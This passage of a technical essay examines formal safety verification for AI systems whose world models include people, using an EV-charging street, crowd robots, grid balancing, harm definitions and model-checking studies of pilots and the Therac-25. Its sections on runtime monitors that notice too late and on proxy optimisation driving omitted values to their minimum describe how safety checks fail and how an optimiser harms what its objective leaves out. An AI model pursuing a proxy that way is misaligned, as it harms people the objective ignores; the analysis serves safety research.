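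For plans without a fixed end, the verifier repeats the calculation until the values settle. These values rise towards the true risk, so stopping early understates it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants of the method that address accuracy and convergence problems. A safety proof needs a variant that also gives an upper bound on the risk.

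### Probabilities known only within limits

The example gave exact probabilities for what happens after each choice, such as 0.6 for another neighbour. More often, a modeller knows only a range. Suilen and colleagues survey models in which an imagined opponent, called "nature", picks the worst probabilities for the decision-maker from a permitted set. The best-known kind is the interval Markov decision process, which sets a lower and upper limit on the probability of each transition.

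Finding the worst probabilities within the intervals is simple. Suppose that 41 cars are charging, and that in the next half-hour the number stays the same with probability 0.3 to 0.7, rises by one with probability 0.2 to 0.6, and rises by two with probability 0.05 to 0.2. From the table above, the risks for these outcomes with one step left are 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The verifier first gives each outcome its lower limit, which leaves 0.45 to distribute. It then raises the most dangerous outcome to its upper limit of 0.2, which takes 0.15. The remaining 0.30 goes to the next most dangerous outcome, raising its probability to 0.5. The worst-case risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56.

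PRISM, a widely used verification tool, does this at every step of the backward calculation, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes. PRISM can also compute the result for the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the two results are far apart, better data on the residents might change the verdict, but more data of the same kind will not help if even the favourable result exceeds δ.

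Whether an interval includes zero can determine whether a specification holds. Suppose the specification requires that a driver's car is eventually charged. If the chance that she remembers to plug in is at least 0.01 each evening, she is certain to remember eventually. If the lower limit is 0, nature can choose 0 every evening, and she never remembers. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that verifiers can use significantly faster algorithms when every interval excludes zero, but need a stronger construction when nature can set a transition's probability to zero. For people, it is often unclear whether the lower limit is zero, because an action that never appears in the record could have probability zero or just be rare.

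The quick method also assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and each action. This ignores connections between hours. If cold weather makes people charge more at seven, it probably does so at nine as well, and a mild evening lowers both. A rectangular model also allows heavy charging at one hour and light charging at the other, even if no real evening would show that pattern. The model remains sound, but the bound is looser. Suilen and colleagues report that, in a standard setting, evaluating a plan takes polynomial time if the choices are separate but is NP-hard if they are connected, so no efficient general method is known or expected. A modeller may therefore have to accept an exaggerated worst case because the accurate one would take too long to compute.

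One way to keep the connections is to list a few complete models, such as one for a street of commuters and one for a street of shift workers. Only one of them applies, and it stays fixed from start to finish. In these "multi-environment" models, good plans use the history, because the first few hours give some evidence of which street it is.

Intervals usually come from data, which limits how strong the guarantee can be. If 30 of the hundred homes charge on one evening, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. Such intervals miss the true value one time in twenty, which is far too often for a guarantee of one in a million. The calculation also treats the homes as independent. If they all responded to the same weather, the data describe only that evening, and the modeller needs data from many evenings to find how much the probability varies.

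### When people respond to the plan

Suppose the plan now includes an announced hour of cheap electricity at ten in the evening. The probability of 0.3 came from evenings without one. In the Alberta trial, a reward that lowered the variable price of electricity by about 19 per cent raised charging in the off-peak hours by 54 per cent. The same proportional rise would take the street's probability to about 0.46, above the interval of 0.2 to 0.4. The transformer would then overload on about three evenings in four, even if the households still decided independently.

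The households would probably not decide independently. Many cars let their owners schedule charging for the cheapest hours, so one announcement can start dozens of them in the same minute. This makes an overload more likely even if nobody charges more often. Suppose the offer is popular on only one evening in ten, when each household charges with probability 0.6, and that on the other evenings the probability falls to about 0.27. Each household still charges on 30 per cent of evenings overall, but the chance of an overload rises from 0.4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

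Bailey and colleagues describe the effect with a sizing rule for transformers that Boiteux and Stasi proposed in 1964. The capacity needed is the sum, over all customers, of *q̄* + λ*K*σ, where *q̄* is a customer's average demand at the peak, σ is how much that demand varies, *K* is how closely the variation coincides with everyone else's, and λ is a safety factor. In the street, σ is 3.2 kilowatts per home. If the homes are independent, *K* is 0.1 and the variations add up to 32 kilowatts. If the homes all charge or don't charge at the same time, *K* is 1 and the variations add up to 321 kilowatts. In the trial, the highest demand from a group of ten cars averaged 24 per cent more with cheap hours than in the control group. The researchers assembled these groups at random and expect real neighbours to be more alike, so the effect could be larger in an actual street.

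As a built-in defence, British charge points wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* also require them to support delays of up to 30 minutes, with a remotely adjustable maximum. The delay makes the load rise gradually, which gives operators time to react, but it hardly lowers the peak. If 60 cars are set to start charging at ten o'clock, the 43rd starts after about seven minutes with a ten-minute maximum and about 21 minutes with a 30-minute maximum. A typical charge lasts about three hours, so all 60 cars are soon charging at once.

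Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that regularities in economic data partly reflect people's decision rules, which people revise when the government changes its policy. A model fitted under the old policy may forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a different policy. Similarly, 0.3 may be an excellent forecast for the street as long as the tariff stays the same, but the verifier has to establish what happens under the tariff it is checking.

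The guarantee also depends on the order of events. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, the decision-maker can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature has to choose without seeing the latest action, but only 55 if nature sees it first. Residents see the price before they decide when to charge, so a verifier that fixes their behaviour before it considers the price solves the easier version of the problem.

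Let *H*(π) be everything people might do under plan π. A single behaviour set remains sound after a change of plan only if it contains *H*(π) for every plan the system could choose. Limits that no plan can alter, such as the number of chargers and their ratings, meet this condition. Tighter sets usually depend on the plan, so the modeller has to describe how people respond to each one, preferably with evidence from trials that varied the plan at random. The Alberta trial supports a claim about how similar drivers respond to a 19 per cent discount, but it provides little evidence about an hour of free electricity. Economists responded to Lucas in a similar way, by building models on tastes and technology, which they hoped policy would not change, though tastes are a less secure basis for a proof than a physical limit such as a fuse.

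Planners may also be able to change the plan so that people's responses matter less. Managed charging does this by leaving the timing to software, and in Alberta it lowered peak demand by 17 per cent relative to the control group. The world model then needs fewer assumptions about how drivers react to prices, although it still needs one about how many override the software.

### Vacuous guarantees and the freezing robot

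A modeller with these worries can keep enlarging the set of things people might do, but eventually no useful plan passes verification. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied this problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

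A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the crowd has 0.55 people per square metre, scattered at random. After one second, each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 7 square metres. Only about 2 per cent of the floor lies outside all of these circles and is certain to be free. After two seconds, less than a millionth is. The behaviour set is sound, but the only plan that passes verification is to stand still. If the specification forbids all contact, even standing still fails, since someone could walk into the robot.

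*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that even perfect knowledge of each person's path is not enough if the planner has no model of cooperation. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only when someone moves towards it and the others make room, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed will not find that gap. This is an instance of the Lucas problem in which the pedestrians' response to the robot's plan makes the plan safer.

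*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* compared planners that model cooperation between people and the robot with planners that do not. The cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A non-cooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An overly cautious model of people therefore does not necessarily make the robot behave more cautiously.

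These comparisons show that modelling cooperation improves typical performance, but they do not provide a worst-case bound. To get a bound by assuming cooperation, the modeller has to remove from *H* every behaviour in which a pedestrian fails to make room, which excludes someone looking at her phone. A compromise is to plan assuming people cooperate, and to prove separately that the robot can still stop in time if the nearest person does not. That proof only has to cover a few people over a short time, so its behaviour set can include a much wider range of behaviour.

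### Making the set smaller

Physical limits are the most dependable way to shrink a behaviour set, because they hold regardless of what people want. But they hold only if the hardware works and the modeller has counted all of it. The 3-kilowatt limit protects the transformer only if nobody charges a second car from an ordinary socket, which the charger's software does not control. Limits on the human body are less exact than limits on chargers. A maximum walking speed of 1.5 metres per second covers most pedestrians but excludes a child running after a ball.

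The modeller can also assume that people obey rules, as safe-distance rules for automated cars do when they set bounds on how other drivers brake and accelerate. This excludes many behaviours at once. In the street, the contract for the cheap tariff might let each household charge only one car at a time, and the proof might assume that everyone complies. Such a proof is useful for deciding who is at fault after an accident. It gives less protection to people who follow the rules, since a few households that ignore the contract can cut off power to all the others. The assumption is also most likely to fail in an emergency or when someone is drunk or confused, which is when people most need protection.

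A third way is to verify a shorter stretch of time, so that people have less opportunity to do something unexpected. Suppose at most one car a minute can arrive in the street. If 30 cars are charging now, the transformer can't overload in the next twelve minutes, whatever the residents intend. The system can run for five minutes at a time, with a new proof required before each extension. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of limited deployment, in which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode if the next verification fails.

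This works only if a safe mode is still available when the period ends. The operator of a charger can reduce the power, but there may be no safe mode for a drug that is already in a patient's blood. The verifier then has to follow the drug's effects until they wear off, together with anything the patient might do in the meantime. Small risks also add up over many periods. A limit of one in a million for each five-minute period allows a risk of about 0.03 per cent a day and 10 per cent a year.

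### Discounting for errors in the model

People may act outside the set, however the modeller chooses it. Dalrymple and colleagues' discount, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is a lower bound on the chance that the model is right in all *n* steps. It assumes that the model has at least a 1 − ε chance of being right in each step, given that it was right in all the steps before. The steps don't have to be independent, but ε has to bound the chance of a new error whatever has happened so far.

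The discount applies on top of the limit δ, so the real probability of harm is at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and ε is 0.1 per cent an hour, the amount added to δ is about 2.4 per cent over a day, almost 24,000 times the agreed limit. Proving a smaller δ would make no practical difference. To reduce the added amount to one in a million, ε would have to be about one error in 24 million hours, or 2,700 years.

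Evidence for such a figure is hard to get. If engineers watch the street for *N* hours and never see anyone leave the set, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*N* an hour. Establishing an ε of 0.1 per cent therefore takes 3,000 hours, or four months. Establishing a rate of one error in 24 million hours would take 72 million hours, or more than eight years of watching a thousand streets. If the tariff changes during those years, the earlier observations become much weaker evidence, because people may respond to the new tariff differently.

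The formula can also be far too pessimistic. Errors about people tend to persist, because a modeller who misunderstands the residents has usually misunderstood them from the first hour. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the street is full of shift workers whom the model excludes, and that the model is otherwise correct. The guarantee then holds with probability 98 per cent, whether the plan lasts a day or a month. Setting ε to 2 per cent, as the formula requires, gives 62 per cent for a day and practically zero for a month. It is more informative to state separately the single chance that the model is wrong about the residents in general and the small hourly chance that something new happens, and shorter plans reduce only the risk from new events.

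The discount also counts every error as harmful, though many are not. If the model predicts that nobody will charge at four in the morning and one driver does, the error does not harm the transformer. An engineer who knows which errors matter can use a smaller ε, but must also justify that judgement.

### When a monitor notices too late

A runtime monitor can replace some of this guesswork with observation, but it must detect that people have left the set and switch to the backup controller early enough for the controller to take effect before harm occurs. A transformer usually allows enough time because it can carry an overload for a short period. There can be less time in traffic, where a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres in the half-second that its software might need to recognise that a pedestrian is not going to wait.

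Probabilities are especially slow to monitor. Suppose the model assumes that each household charges with a probability of at most 0.4, and the cheap hour has raised it to 0.46. A count of 46 cars would not prove the increase, since a street at 0.4 produces 46 or more on about one evening in eight. If the engineers want a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent, the monitor can raise an alarm only when at least 52 cars charge on the same evening. At 0.46, that happens about once a week. By then the transformer will have been overloaded five or six times. Pooling counts across evenings shortens the delay to roughly four evenings, which is still too long if a single overload can cut off someone's dialysis machine.

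The monitor would work better if it measured the load directly and raised the alarm before the load reached the limit. An alarm at 38 cars leaves room for four more to start charging while the backup controller throttles the chargers. But 38 or more cars also charge on about one evening in 19 when every household has a charging probability of 0.3, and on about seven evenings in ten when it is 0.4. Residents would therefore often wait longer for their cars even though nobody had left the behaviour set.

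## Theory: harms the model or the specification leaves out

Most drivers will hardly notice when a monitor throttles their chargers, but the delay may be dangerous for one of them. A world model that contains only the electrical load does not represent this difference.

### Two evenings, one model state

Suppose a model of a ten-home street records only how many cars have reached their target charge by midnight, and the number is nine on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the owner of the tenth car is asleep, but on Tuesday she is in labour and her battery is too low to get her to hospital. Both evenings are the same state in the model. The verifier uses only the plan, the model and the specification, which are the same on both evenings, so it must return the same verdict.

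More generally, let α(*x*) be the model state that represents the real situation *x*. If α(*x*) = α(*y*), every statement in the model's variables is either true of both situations or false of both. So if only *x* is harmful, no specification written in those variables can forbid *x* and allow *y*.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a state description detailed enough to express the specification. They note that a more abstract description can make verification easier but predictions less accurate. But even a sound model can omit every harm. For example, a model whose only state is "the world exists" always predicts correctly, but nobody could use it to write a rule against hurting people.

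The cautious remedy is to call a model state unsafe if any situation it covers is harmful. A plan that provably avoids unsafe states then avoids the harm. But in the street example, "nine cars charged" becomes unsafe because it covers Tuesday's situation. Every other state except "ten cars charged" becomes unsafe too, so if the transformer cannot charge ten cars by midnight, no plan passes verification.

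The remedy would be less restrictive if the model also recorded whether each household urgently needed its car. A state would then be unsafe only if a household with an urgent need had no charge in its car. For ten interchangeable homes, this would raise the number of states from 11 to 286, which a verifier can easily handle. Getting the information is harder, since residents would have to tell a charging company about pregnancies and illnesses.

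The engineers could use a statistic instead. If at most one driver in 10,000 has an emergency on a given night and the plan leaves five cars uncharged, the probability of stranding someone is at most 0.05 per cent. That is still 500 times a limit of one in a million. The statistic also has to hold for the cars that the plan leaves uncharged. A planner that saves money by not charging cars that seldom leave the drive may be selecting people who are ill, and who are therefore more likely to have an emergency.

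All of this depends on somebody having thought of the harm. An engineer who has never considered that someone might go into labour at midnight will not mark the state as unsafe, add the variable or look up the statistic.

### Five kinds of omission

A guarantee can miss a harm because the model omits a person, the specification ignores a variable, totals across people hide who is harmed, the proof covers too short a period, or nobody knows how to measure it.

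People are easiest to omit when they are not users of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, as one application, a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering. Its specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, and its world model covers climate dynamics under various interventions. Neither includes farmers, so a plan that moved the rain away from their fields might satisfy the specification. Nobody could add a clause about their harvests without first adding harvests to the model.

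In other cases the model includes the variable but the specification leaves it out. The district model includes the charge in each battery, but its specification covers only power cuts. This kind of omission is the easiest to find and to repair. An auditor can list the variables missing from the specification and ask, for each, whether anyone would mind if it took its worst value. The repair needs only another line in the specification, because the model already distinguishes a full battery from an empty one.

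Total harm can hide how harm is distributed, even when the model includes everyone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare policies that cause one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but people would feel quite differently about a policy that harmed only members of one group, such as poor African Americans, than about one that harmed people at random. They propose a penalty whenever a group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. Here the population's average is 0.01 units. If all the victims belong to a group of 5,000, that group's average is 0.2, twenty times as high. The method works only if someone names the groups in advance and the model records who belongs to them. A grid model with a single "value of lost load" for all unserved electricity cannot make this distinction,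 since it counts a kilowatt-hour for a dialysis machine the same as one for a patio heater.

A proof can miss harms that appear after the period it models. If a proof about one night ends at six in the morning, it does not cover an illness that develops two days later because a power cut at half past five interrupted a patient's dialysis. Optimisation makes this worse, because the cheapest schedule for the night ends with every battery at the lowest charge the specification allows. A longer horizon would help, but assumptions about people become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Engineers can also put a condition on the final state, such as a minimum charge in every battery.

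Dignity, autonomy and freedom from fear have no accepted unit of measurement. Even "harm" is vague, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, because people disagree about borderline cases. A proxy may measure something else, as when an American health algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Counting complaints is a poor measure of fear, since frightened people may not complain. Sometimes it is better to protect something a good depends on than to measure the good itself. For example, a rule that the override button must always work protects part of a driver's autonomy, and a verifier can check it. Ammann wants tools that help people put tacit requirements into words, including requirements that several parties each know only in part. Such tools might produce more rules of this kind.

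### What optimisation does to omitted values

Omissions would matter less if the omitted quantities stayed roughly where they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which they do not. A person values *L* attributes of the world, and an AI system maximises a proxy that mentions only some of them. The assumptions are:

- The person's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
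- Only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute. At the limit, improving one attribute means reducing another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

If this process settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

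Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these has a score. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and no score can fall below zero.

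| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, so a short trial would look like a success. The loss of diversity and well-being outweighs the gains only later.

The damage in this example is limited because attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It shows that optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is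 either impossible or undesirable. Without compactness, the loss is not guaranteed for every proxy.

Utility can fall fast when the proxy omits an attribute. Suppose the proxy is *x*, the omitted attribute is *y*, *x* + *y* can be at most 0, and utility is *U* = −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*). Utility is highest at *x* = *y* = 0, where it is −2. If the system raises *x* to 3 and lowers *y* to −3, utility falls to about −20. At *x* = 6 and *y* = −6, it is about −403.

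Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the system must hold every omitted attribute constant, raising a suitable proxy also raises utility. In the example, though, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so the system could not improve anything. It does better if people also revise the proxy at intervals, each time pairing the attribute that yields the most utility per unit of resource with the one that yields the least. Trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5 and utility to 18. Trading well-being for engagement then brings utility to 20, the maximum. But this procedure requires people to measure well-being, which the designers left out because they could not measure it.

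A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except for a small reward at an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward per step is low. If the proxy pays *M*/20 for every step at the instrumental goal, the agent maximises its average by staying there forever.

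Unlike such objectives, a safety specification only sets limits. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, so that nothing is left to optimise. Suppose the designers ask for revenue and engagement of at least 3 each, instead of as much as possible. The system can then stop with both at 3 and the other two attributes at 6.4 each, where true utility is 18.8. But it can also meet the specification with the other two at 0, where true utility is only 6.

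A planner usually has an objective as well as a specification, and pursuing the objective can harm whatever the specification leaves unprotected. For example, a charging system that minimises cost, subject to a limit on power cuts, will still run batteries down if that saves money. The limit gives the system no reason to do this, but the cost objective does. Each good that people care about therefore needs its own lower limit.

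### Harm compared with what?

A specification could instead forbid harm in general, but then someone has to define harm. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three accounts, which can give different answers for the same patient. Suppose a drug slows a patient's disease but does not stop it. She is harmed on the temporal account, because she is worse off than before, but not on the counterfactual account, because she would be even worse off without the drug. The answer on the non-comparative account depends on whether she is now badly off.

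*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a formula. The formula compares an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment, for the same person in the same circumstances. If her utility is *U* after the action and would have been *U*₀ after the default, the harm is max(0, *U*₀ − *U*) and the benefit is max(0, *U* − *U*₀), each averaged over whatever is uncertain. Because the formula measures harm and benefit separately, one patient's gain does not cancel another's loss.

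Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. A harsh drug cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, regardless of who would have survived without it. Out of 100 patients:

| Without the drug | With the drug | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die | Survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would die | Die | 20 | 10 |
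| Would survive | Survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would survive | Die | 0 | 10 |

Both drugs leave 80 patients alive, so an AI system that only counts survivors rates them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the mild drug because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment. To reproduce this preference, they subtract λ times the harm from utility, where λ expresses how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm.

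A randomised trial cannot reveal the ten deaths in the bottom row, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. In the trial, 50 per cent of patients would survive without treatment and 80 per cent with either drug. Those figures are compatible with a drug that kills anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of all patients when they would have lived without it. The figure of ten comes from assuming that the harsh drug kills at random. With only the trial results, a cautious verifier would have to assume 20 per cent for both drugs, so the world model needs to include how each drug works.

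Such a model can make it possible to reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues used trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, to model how its effect depends on the dose. A somewhat lower dose reduced harm by 90 per cent and the average benefit by only 2 per cent. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based on actual outcomes alone is reliable. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour needlessly harmful actions, even if engineers retrained the system.

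*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms the person if it leaves them below that level and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused the worse outcome. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in a European country where he cannot.

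The definition from Beckers and colleagues assigns different amounts of harm to the two drugs. If patients can expect a cure, the harsh drug harms the 20 per cent whom it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway. With the mild drug, 20 per cent also die, but the harsh drug would have cured four fifths of them, so choosing the mild drug harms 16 per cent of patients. Beckers and colleagues think no treatment is the wrong default here, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues allow other defaults. If clinical guidelines require the mild drug, a doctor who withholds it can harm the patient relative to the guidelines.

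The definitions also differ in how they handle a harm that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The drone still harmed the refugees. Their definition captures this by letting an analyst hold some facts fixed, such as that the rebels did not attack, while changing the drone's action. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by counting only the action's direct effect on the victims.

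Another objection to holding facts fixed is that it can find harm where there is none. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer does not swim out to save him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer did not. If we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, we must conclude that a rescue would have worked and that the officer harmed the soldier. In fact the officer could not have saved him, because the first sniper would have shot him during the rescue.

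### Is avoiding harm worth more deaths?

Giving harm some extra weight is strongly intuitive. As Beckers and colleagues note, counting lives alone would favour killing a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five dying patients. But Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm generally lets more people die. They quote the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who call the approach "dangerously misguided".

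The harsh drug shows how this happens. Beckers and colleagues describe a rule under which a doctor treats a patient only if

Pr(benefit) > (1 + λ) · Pr(harm).

With λ = 0, this is the usual rule of treating whenever treatment raises average survival. The harsh drug has a 40 per cent chance of benefit and a 10 per cent chance of harm. With λ = 4 the right-hand side is 50 per cent, so the doctor must withhold the drug. If no other treatment is available, 50 of 100 patients then die instead of 20.

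Mueller and Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, objected strongly to the idea that a rational decision-maker might ignore counterfactuals and use only the effects of interventions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered with a proof that counterfactual and interventional analyses always agree on what is harmful, so supporters and opponents of counterfactuals would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

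This agreement does not determine which λ to use. A λ of 3 means that a drug must save more than four patients for each one it kills, and no theorem can show whether that is the right rate. A stricter rule against causing harm may lead to more deaths. Whoever chooses λ may also need a more detailed measure of outcomes than survival. According to *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, most work on counterfactual harm considers only two possible outcomes, but a power cut can last a minute or a week.

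### When doing nothing causes a blackout

Ammann's thesis gives an example specification that limits the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", the same baseline as in the original Safeguarded AI plan. This baseline can fail badly in grid balancing, one of the intended uses.

Suppose an AI system runs the grid for a million homes, and on a freezing evening demand is about to exceed supply. If nobody acts, the grid will collapse, as the Texas grid nearly did in 2021, and every home will lose power for ten hours. The system could prevent this by cutting off 50,000 homes for one hour each. It could also prevent it by cutting off 200,000 homes, including the same 50,000, for five hours each, which would cost the operator less. The table shows how many home-hours without power count as harm under three baselines.

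| Baseline | One-hour cuts | Five-hour cuts | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-hour cuts, as human operators would order | 0 | 950,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Uninterrupted supply | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Relative to doing nothing, the five-hour cuts harm nobody, because everyone would otherwise have lost power for longer. The specification cannot reject either the cuts or the blackout.

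The same baseline can also be too strict. Suppose a nearby village of 100 homes has its own power station and would keep its lights on during the collapse. Suppose also that the only way to save the grid is to take the village's power for an hour, which is certain to leave the villagers worse off than if the system had done nothing. A specification that limits each person's risk of such harm to one in a million would forbid this plan but allow the system to do nothing, leaving a million homes without power for ten hours.

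Uninterrupted supply is a better baseline for comparing the plans, but on this evening no plan would meet a strict limit. The specification therefore needs another rule for emergencies, such as choosing the plan with the least total harm. It also needs a limit for each home or district, because a rule about totals would allow the operator to cut off the same poor district every time.

The result also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer assumes Bob, the driver, would need ten seconds to react, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was the collision, which would have injured him more severely, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, and the manufacturer can argue the harm was justified. Bob says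 he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the harm is strict. Similarly, the five-hour cuts look justified in a model where the only alternative is collapse, but not in one that includes the one-hour cuts.

For a system that already runs the grid, "doing nothing" is ambiguous. It could mean freezing the last settings, switching the system off or handing control to human operators, and each could end differently. The outcome can also change over the years. In the system's first winter, experienced operators might take over within minutes and order the one-hour cuts. Ten years later the company may have closed the control room, so switching the system off would bring down the grid. The same specification would then permit almost anything short of a total blackout.

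## Verification studies with operators, patients and robot users in the model

Whether human operators could still take over a power grid within minutes depends on what they know about the system and how they react to it. Researchers have included such people in formal models since the 1990s, mostly for cockpits and medical devices. They usually use a model checker, which explores every state the model can reach. If a state violates the specification, the checker prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there.

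### A pilot's belief as one variable

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set the autopilot of his MD-88 to that altitude, which armed a "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. He noticed as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500, in airspace that could have been assigned to another aircraft.

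*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) represented the pilot with a single true-or-false variable for whether he expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. This variable changes only when he presses the capture button or the aircraft reaches that altitude. A separate small model describes the autopilot. The specification requires the pilot's variable to be true exactly when the autopilot is set to level off. The model checker tried the buttons and events in every order and found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

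Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by hand and proposed a repair that kept the capture function armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. When Rushby added the repair to his model, the checker found a new mismatch. Pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture function, although the pilot would still expect it to work. After he corrected that, the checker found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during levelling-off would think she had cancelled it, but the aircraft would continue to level off. After one more change, the checker found no mismatch in any of the model's seven reachable states.

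He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation can flip at any moment. If she checks an indicator light before every action, her expectation is always correct just after she acts. In this model, she never misreads the light or forgets to look at it.

Rushby did not take the mental model from any pilot, and he did not know whether his autopilot model matched the real one. This mattered little for finding flaws, because a plausible mental model is enough to find one, and a real captain had already made this mistake. The final result of "no error" is much weaker evidence, because it covers only pilots with this expectation. The repaired autopilot would also surprise a pilot who thinks that changing the climb rate cancels the capture function.

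### Generating an operator's mistakes

Letting the operator press any button at any time avoids guessing at beliefs, but for many systems it makes every proof fail, because a pilot, for example, can always crash an aircraft. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) start from the correct procedure, which human-factors engineers often write down anyway, and let software add mistakes, up to a maximum number set by the analyst. At each step the operator may leave out the action, repeat it, or perform any other available action before it, after it or in its place.

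One study tested its method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with x-rays, which need about 100 times the beam current. In x-ray mode a spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam, and without it the dose can be lethal. The specification requires that the beam never fire at x-ray power while the spreader is out of place.

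With no mistakes the specification held in all 1,648 states. With one mistake allowed, the checker found a counterexample after 44 seconds:

1. The patient needs the electron beam, but the operator presses "X" for x-rays. The machine sets the beam to x-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. She sees the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back and presses "E". The spreader moves out, and the beam begins to change to the lower power.
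3. She confirms the treatment, and the display shows that the beam is ready, although it is still at x-ray power.
4. She fires the beam.

The operator's only mistake is the first key press. After that she follows the procedure exactly, but correcting her mistake puts the patient in danger. Bolton and colleagues changed the display to show "ready" only when the beam has reached the right power. The specification then held for up to four mistakes.

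The flaw closely resembles one in the real Therac-25, which is good evidence that the method finds problems that matter. The guarantee for the redesigned machine covers less than it appears to. The model has no clock, so it cannot show how fast the operator would have to type, and the software does not generate timing mistakes, such as acting too early. The model also has no patient, only a beam and a spreader. By making two mistakes, the operator could select and confirm x-rays for a patient who needs the electron beam. The patient would get the wrong treatment with the spreader in place, and the specification would still hold.

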